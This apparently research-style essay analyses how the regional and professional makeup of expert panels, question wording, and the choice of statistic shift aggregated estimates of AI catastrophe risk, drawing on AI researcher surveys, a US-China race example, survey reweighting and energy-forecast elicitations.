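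A panel's geographic mix affects average trust in some organisations more than others. If half of the respondents had come from the United States and half from China, average trust in the Chinese government would have been 0.72, almost twice the published 0.38, while average trust in the United Nations would have been 1.79, close to the published 1.74. Respondents in all three regions had similarly low trust in the military of the country where they did research. They also had broadly similar views on military work, and most strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons.

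If a panel is meant to represent the public, differences between experts and the public may matter more than differences between regions. The American public gave the United Nations an average rating of 1.06, compared with 1.73 from American-educated researchers. Researchers' averages ranged only from 1.58 to 1.81 across the three regions, so inviting more researchers from abroad would not bring a panel much closer to American public opinion.

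The 2019 conference survey also can't represent researchers living in China, because very few took part. Although 39% of respondents had first degrees from Asia, only 12% worked there. Another 54% worked in North America and 33% in Europe. Of the 66 people who rated the Chinese military, 60 did their research in the United States. People who stayed in China may trust their government more than emigrants do, or feel less free to criticise it.

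These answers are now dated; OpenAI, for example, had changed from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company only months before the survey. No later survey of AI researchers seems to have repeated the question and published regional results. In the 272-person Delphi study presented in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, panelists judged who was most responsible for addressing each risk, but too few of them came from outside Europe and North America to compare individual countries. The UN's Global Pulse Check had a wider mix of countries but measured concern about harms rather than trust.

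### The dispute over China's commitment to a race

Critics of the race narrative argue that Americans project their own companies' ambitions onto China. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as concentrating on the most advanced models and China on rapid adoption and cheaper, "good enough" ones. According to Futurism, private investment last year was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this leaves out government money.

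If the critics are right, a panel dominated by Americans could overestimate how determined China is to build AGI first. Its members would get much of their information from sources that assume a race. For example, the security company Recorded Future (2025) analyses a competition for "AI supremacy" and judges China unlikely to win it on its "desired timeline". Translation could add to the error. The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, and so is a word in China's 2017 AI plan, which sets the goal of becoming the world's *zhuyao* (主要) centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Zhuyao* can mean "primary" or merely "major". But the plan also calls for China to reach a world-leading level, so it is ambitious on either reading.

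On the other hand, Chinese respondents could be the ones who are misled. The government has reasons to reassure foreigners, and its own experts may believe the reassurance or feel obliged to repeat it. The students in Beijing who favoured cooperation with the United States were also agreeing with official policy. Official goals may matter less than what companies do. DeepSeek caught up with the best American model, at least briefly, although AGI was not the government's declared priority. The government could also change its goal quickly if an American company seemed close to AGI.

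Both sides could be partly right, because "commitment to a race" can mean several things. Ministers might care mostly about factories while the founders of a few companies try to build AGI, and both might speed up if they thought the United States was about to win. A panel question should specify whether it is about the government's current aims, the companies' aims, or how either would respond to an American breakthrough.

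The 2019 survey offers little support for the idea that American researchers are unusually worried about the race. Respondents rated reducing the risks of US-China competition as the least important of the 13 issues, with an average of 1.77. People from China rated it highest, at 2.26, followed by people from the United States (1.90) and Europe (1.59). The difference between the Chinese and American averages could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some respondents may have considered the risk real but thought companies and governments could do little about it. The American public rated the issue at 2.52, so it may worry more about the race than American researchers do. But these answers are several years old, and the survey asked researchers, not the policy experts who join panels like LEAP.

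Chan's testimony also shows that a panel can hear the case against the race narrative without Chinese members, because an American committee heard it from an analyst who follows Chinese policy. Members in China could still report how companies and officials interpret the published plans.

### How a mistaken belief about a rival could change a catastrophe estimate

Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the United States pauses development. Its members all accept the LEAP medians of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and they assume that progress will be rapid if Chinese developers continue at full speed and slow otherwise. The panel thinks there is an 80% chance that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, but the true chance is 40% (the 80% and 40% are invented).

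| | Chance that Chinese developers continue | Chance of catastrophe with a US pause | Reduction from 10% without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's belief | 80% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| Correct belief | 40% | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2% | 4.8 points |

The panel overestimates the chance of catastrophe by 3.2 points, even though its views on AI itself are correct. It also makes the pause look only a third as useful as it is, and this error could matter more to a government deciding whether to pause. If the panel instead believed 40% when the truth was 80%, the pause would look three times as useful as it is.

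Nobody knows whether a mostly American panel is more likely to overestimate China's determination because of the race narrative, or to underestimate it because its members take Chinese statements about safety at face value. It is equally unclear whether the panel would overestimate or underestimate the chance that China would keep to a treaty, or that its regulators would stop a dangerous model. A mostly Chinese panel could make the same kinds of mistakes about the United States.

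Even if researchers established that American panels overestimate China's determination, other mistaken beliefs could offset the effect on the panels' estimate of catastrophe. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that most AI forecasts assume a war over Taiwan would be largely about AI, but that it could start before either side takes AGI seriously. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so such a war could slow AI progress. A panel that ignored this possibility might put the risk from AI too high and the risk from war too low. A 2026 risk report by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, draws on consultations with security experts in China. It lists tensions in the Taiwan Strait and the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries among the foreseeable, high-probability risks, and a partial bursting of the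 AI bubble among the less likely ones.

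## How far could a different mix of countries move the catastrophe probability?

Changing the share of Asian respondents could plausibly move the average catastrophe probability by two or three percentage points. Including more people from regions that surveys barely reach could move it by about five points, depending on what those people think. These changes are large relative to an estimate of 5% to 10%, but the wording of the question and the kind of expert who answers it can shift the estimate as much or more.

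### Changing Asia's share

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10% among people with first degrees from Asia and 5% among those with first degrees from Europe or North America. As a rough illustration, suppose each group's average equals its median, and people from other regions also average 5%. The illustration uses the regional shares from the comparison on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

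| Asia's share of respondents | Average probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 39% (actual) | 6.9% |
| 60% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

Each ten-point increase in Asia's percentage share raises the average by half a point, so a panel with few Asian members would understate the 2023 average by at most about two points.

This illustration is flawed because it averages regional medians, and that average is not the median of the combined group. Its 6.9% matches neither actual result from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which respondents to the general version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

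The real median, 5%, would move in jumps. Overall, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. That total would fit an invented split in which 52% of Asian respondents and 44% of everyone else did so. Asians would then have to make up 75% of the panel, up from 39%, before the median reached 10%. If the split were 59% and 39%, they would have to make up 55%. Under either invented split, cutting Asia's share of the panel to 10% would probably leave the median at 5%.

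The mean would respond to every change in the mix, but Grace and colleagues don't report regional means. The regional means must average 16.2%, which still leaves many possibilities:

| Assumed difference in means | Asia | Everyone else | Panel mean if Asia is 10% | Panel mean if Asia is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Asia 5 points higher | 19.3% | 14.3% | 14.8% | 17.3% |
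| Asia twice as high | 23.3% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 18.7% |
| Asia 5 points lower | 13.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% | 15.1% |

The last row is possible even though Asia has the higher median. If nine people in a region answer 5% and one answers 95%, their median is 5% and their mean is 14%. If ten people elsewhere all answer 10%, their median is higher but their mean is lower. So the published medians don't show whether adding Asian respondents would raise the mean. If the public data include region, they could show which row is closest.

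### Regions with almost no respondents

Only 72 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison took their first degrees outside Asia, Europe and North America. Africa, South America and Oceania have about a quarter of the world's people. Suppose these other regions should count for 25% of the panel, while the three main regions keep their current proportions in the remaining 75%. In the original illustration, the three main regions average 7.0%. If the others average *x*, the panel's average is:

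0.75 × 7.0% + 0.25 × *x*

| Average answer in other regions | Panel average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 30.3% |

If the other regions' average is between 1% and 20%, the panel's average is between 5.5% and 10.3%. The 1% and 20% limits are a judgement, and readers who reject them can use the first and last rows, which require no assumption. The width of the panel's range is the other regions' weight (0.25) times the width of their assumed range (19 points), or 4.75 points, so surveying another 10,000 Europeans would not narrow it.

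The averages for other groups could be just as uncertain. If another 10% of the target population were researchers in China who publish only in Chinese, and their average could also be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the range would widen to between 4.9% and 11.6%.

The answers from the 72 people who did take part are of limited help. Grace and colleagues report their answers about HLMI's outcomes only combined with those of Europeans, who outnumber them seven to one. Some of the 72 may also be Australians, whose answers would be a poor guide to opinion in Nigeria.

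The range also depends on how the organisers combine probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that differences between very small probabilities barely change an ordinary average. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%. Organisers could instead convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), take the geometric mean, and convert the result back into a probability. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

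In the example above, the geometric mean ranges from 4.2% to 8.9%, compared with 5.5% to 10.3% for the ordinary average. If people in the other regions typically answered 0.1%, the geometric mean would be 2.4%, while the ordinary average would fall only slightly below 5.5%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so organisers would have to replace zeros with a small number, and the result would depend on which number they chose.

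Using the median limits how much people missing from the panel could change the result. If they make up a quarter of the target population, including them can't move the median below the 33rd percentile of everyone else's answers or above the 67th, even if they all answer 0% or all answer 100%. Organisers could calculate those two percentiles from their existing data and publish them beside the median.

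### The cost of reweighting

Organisers who have at least some respondents from every region can reweight them, so that each region counts for its share of the target population. Suppose the target is 35% Asia, 20% Europe, 20% North America and 25% other regions. Each person's weight is the region's target share divided by its share of respondents:

| First degree | Respondents | Actual share | Target share | Weight per person | Target share² ÷ respondents |
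|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 624 | 39% | 35% | 0.90 | 0.000196 |
| Europe | 499 | 31% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.000080 |
| North America | 414 | 26% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.000097 |
| Other regions | 72 | 4% | 25% | 5.59 | 0.000868 |
| Total | 1,609 | 100% | 100% | | 0.001241 |

One person from the other regions now counts almost nine times as much as one European, so the result depends heavily on 72 people. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise as the weighted sample. If *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight, the usual formula is:

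effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ²

When everyone in a region has the same weight, this simplifies to 1 divided by the sum of the last column. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.001241, or about 806, so reweighting reduces precision as much as discarding half the answers would. For the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question, the equivalent would be about 660.

The formula assumes that answers are about equally spread out in every region. If their standard deviation is 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the margin of error for the mean grows from 1.0 to 1.4 points. That modest increase is worth accepting to correct a bias of several points, but not if experts in different regions give similar answers.

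Recruiting more people from regions whose respondents have large weights is far more efficient than just making the survey bigger. Another 1,000 Asian respondents would raise the effective sample size from 806 to only about 890. Another 200 people from the other regions would raise it to about 1,660, because respondents there would no longer need such large weights.

These weights correct for where respondents took their first degrees. Weighting by where respondents live would require counts that the organisers haven't published. According to AI Impacts, the service that paid respondents used their IP addresses to determine their country, so a rough count may be possible.

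### Why weights can't repair an empty group

An invited panel may have no members from a region, and weighting can't fix this because there are no answers to weight. If the organisers increase everyone else's weight instead, they assume that the missing people would have given the same average as the rest. In the earlier illustration, that would leave the average at 7.0%. If they give the missing quarter's weight to Asian members, the average becomes 7.8%. The data can't show which average is right, because the difference comes entirely from what the organisers assume about the missing people.

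Having one or two members from a region makes weighting possible but barely improves the estimate. Suppose a panel of 50 includes two people from regions that should count for 25%. After weighting, its effective sample size is about 23. If one of those two changes her answer from 5% to 50%, the panel's average rises by 5.6 points. Assuming the same standard deviation as before, organisers would need about 60 people from a region to estimate its mean to within five points, which is more than the total membership of many invited panels.

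A small panel must therefore recruit more people, publish a range for the missing regions, or restrict its claims to the regions it covers. The last option requires no extra resources, since a panel of Americans and Europeans can accurately report what its members think without describing them as the world's experts.

### Question wording and type of respondent

The means for the three randomly assigned extinction questions of 2023 show how much wording matters:

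| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These results can't all be taken literally. Extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet the median and mean answers were higher for the second version, perhaps because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between the medians is as large as the gap between Asia and the other regions.

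The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI was only 9%, although that question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, have raised the probability. Grace and colleagues describe answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means. AI Impacts keeps several wordings because answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to wording.

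The kind of person who answers can matter more still. Grace and colleagues report these medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
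| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The median AI expert gave a probability eight times as high as the median superforecaster. If a panel were half superforecasters averaging 0.38% and half AI experts averaging 3%, its average would be 1.7%, and replacing the superforecasters with more AI experts would nearly double it. But the AI experts' interval is so wide that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. A small expert group like the tournament's is also a poor place to look for regional differences, because even a twofold difference between regions could easily fall within an interval that wide.

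Self-selected audiences can differ from researchers by even more percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median was in the 40% to 60% band. These figures are only loosely comparable with the researchers' 16.2%, because the survey changed the wording, offered bands instead of a blank box and took place more than two years later. The paper also attributes part of the difference to who chose to attend.

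In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. That difference is almost as large as the regional one. It may exist because worried people think about AI more, rather than because thinking about AI makes people more worried. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%, so not every change in the type of respondent moves the median.

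| What changes | Statistic | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia's share, from 10% to 60% | Illustrative average | 5.5% | 8.0% | 1.5 |
| Other regions' average, from 1% to 20% | Illustrative average | 5.5% | 10.3% | 1.9 |
| Version of the extinction question | Mean | 14.4% | 19.4% | 1.3 |
| Version of the extinction question | Median | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Amount of earlier thought | Median | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
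| Superforecasters or AI experts | Median | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Median or mean of the same answers | Both | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |

The first two rows show changes to a whole panel's average, while the rows on earlier thought and on superforecasters compare separate groups. Mixing those groups in one panel would move its average less than the ratios suggest. Even so, readers learn more about a figure from knowing whether it is a median from AI experts or a mean from a public audience than from knowing what share of the panel is Asian.

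The regional figures could still be harder to correct. Organisers can randomise the wording and publish every version, or report superforecasters and AI experts separately, but neither method supplies the views of people they never reached.

Differences between regions can also reflect the types of people recruited in each. If a panel recruits engineers in California and policy experts in Nairobi, a difference in their answers may come from their professions rather than their countries. To measure the effect of region, organisers need to recruit similar people in each place.

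### Regional effects in energy forecasts

In *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined three elicitations from the United States and Europe on what nuclear power will cost in 2030. They used a regression to separate the effects of the experts' backgrounds, the reactor technologies and the design of each elicitation.

American experts' median expected costs were 22% lower than European experts'. Profession had effects of similar size. Public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts 32% higher. Recruiting more industry experts could therefore move a panel's forecast as much as recruiting more Europeans. American experts were also less confident than Europeans, so a panel's mix of nationalities affected its stated uncertainty as well as its central estimate.

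The regional difference was smaller than the uncertainty within a single expert's forecast. On average, the gap between an expert's 10th and 90th percentile estimates was 58% of the median. If a European expert expected a reactor to cost $5,000 per kilowatt (an invented figure), the average gap would be $2,900, while the typical American estimate would be $1,100 lower.

If Asian respondents' average catastrophe probability were also 22% higher than everyone else's, at 6.1% instead of 5%, raising their share from 10% to 60% would move the panel's average by only about half a percentage point. But the comparison with reactor costs may not carry over to AI. Reactor costs can vary by place, so American and European experts might disagree partly because they have different projects in mind, whereas the chance of human extinction is the same everywhere. Engineers also have decades of construction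 costs to learn from, which could keep their forecasts closer together than forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The energy studies are more useful as a model for measuring the effect. *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* draws on the judgments of 30 American and 30 European experts. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 elicitations, covering 169 experts and five energy technologies, in a common format. Each elicitation was small, but together they varied enough for researchers to estimate how the choice of experts and the survey design affected confidence. AI risk panels could pool their results in the same way if they asked at least one identically worded question about catastrophe and recorded each member's country and profession.
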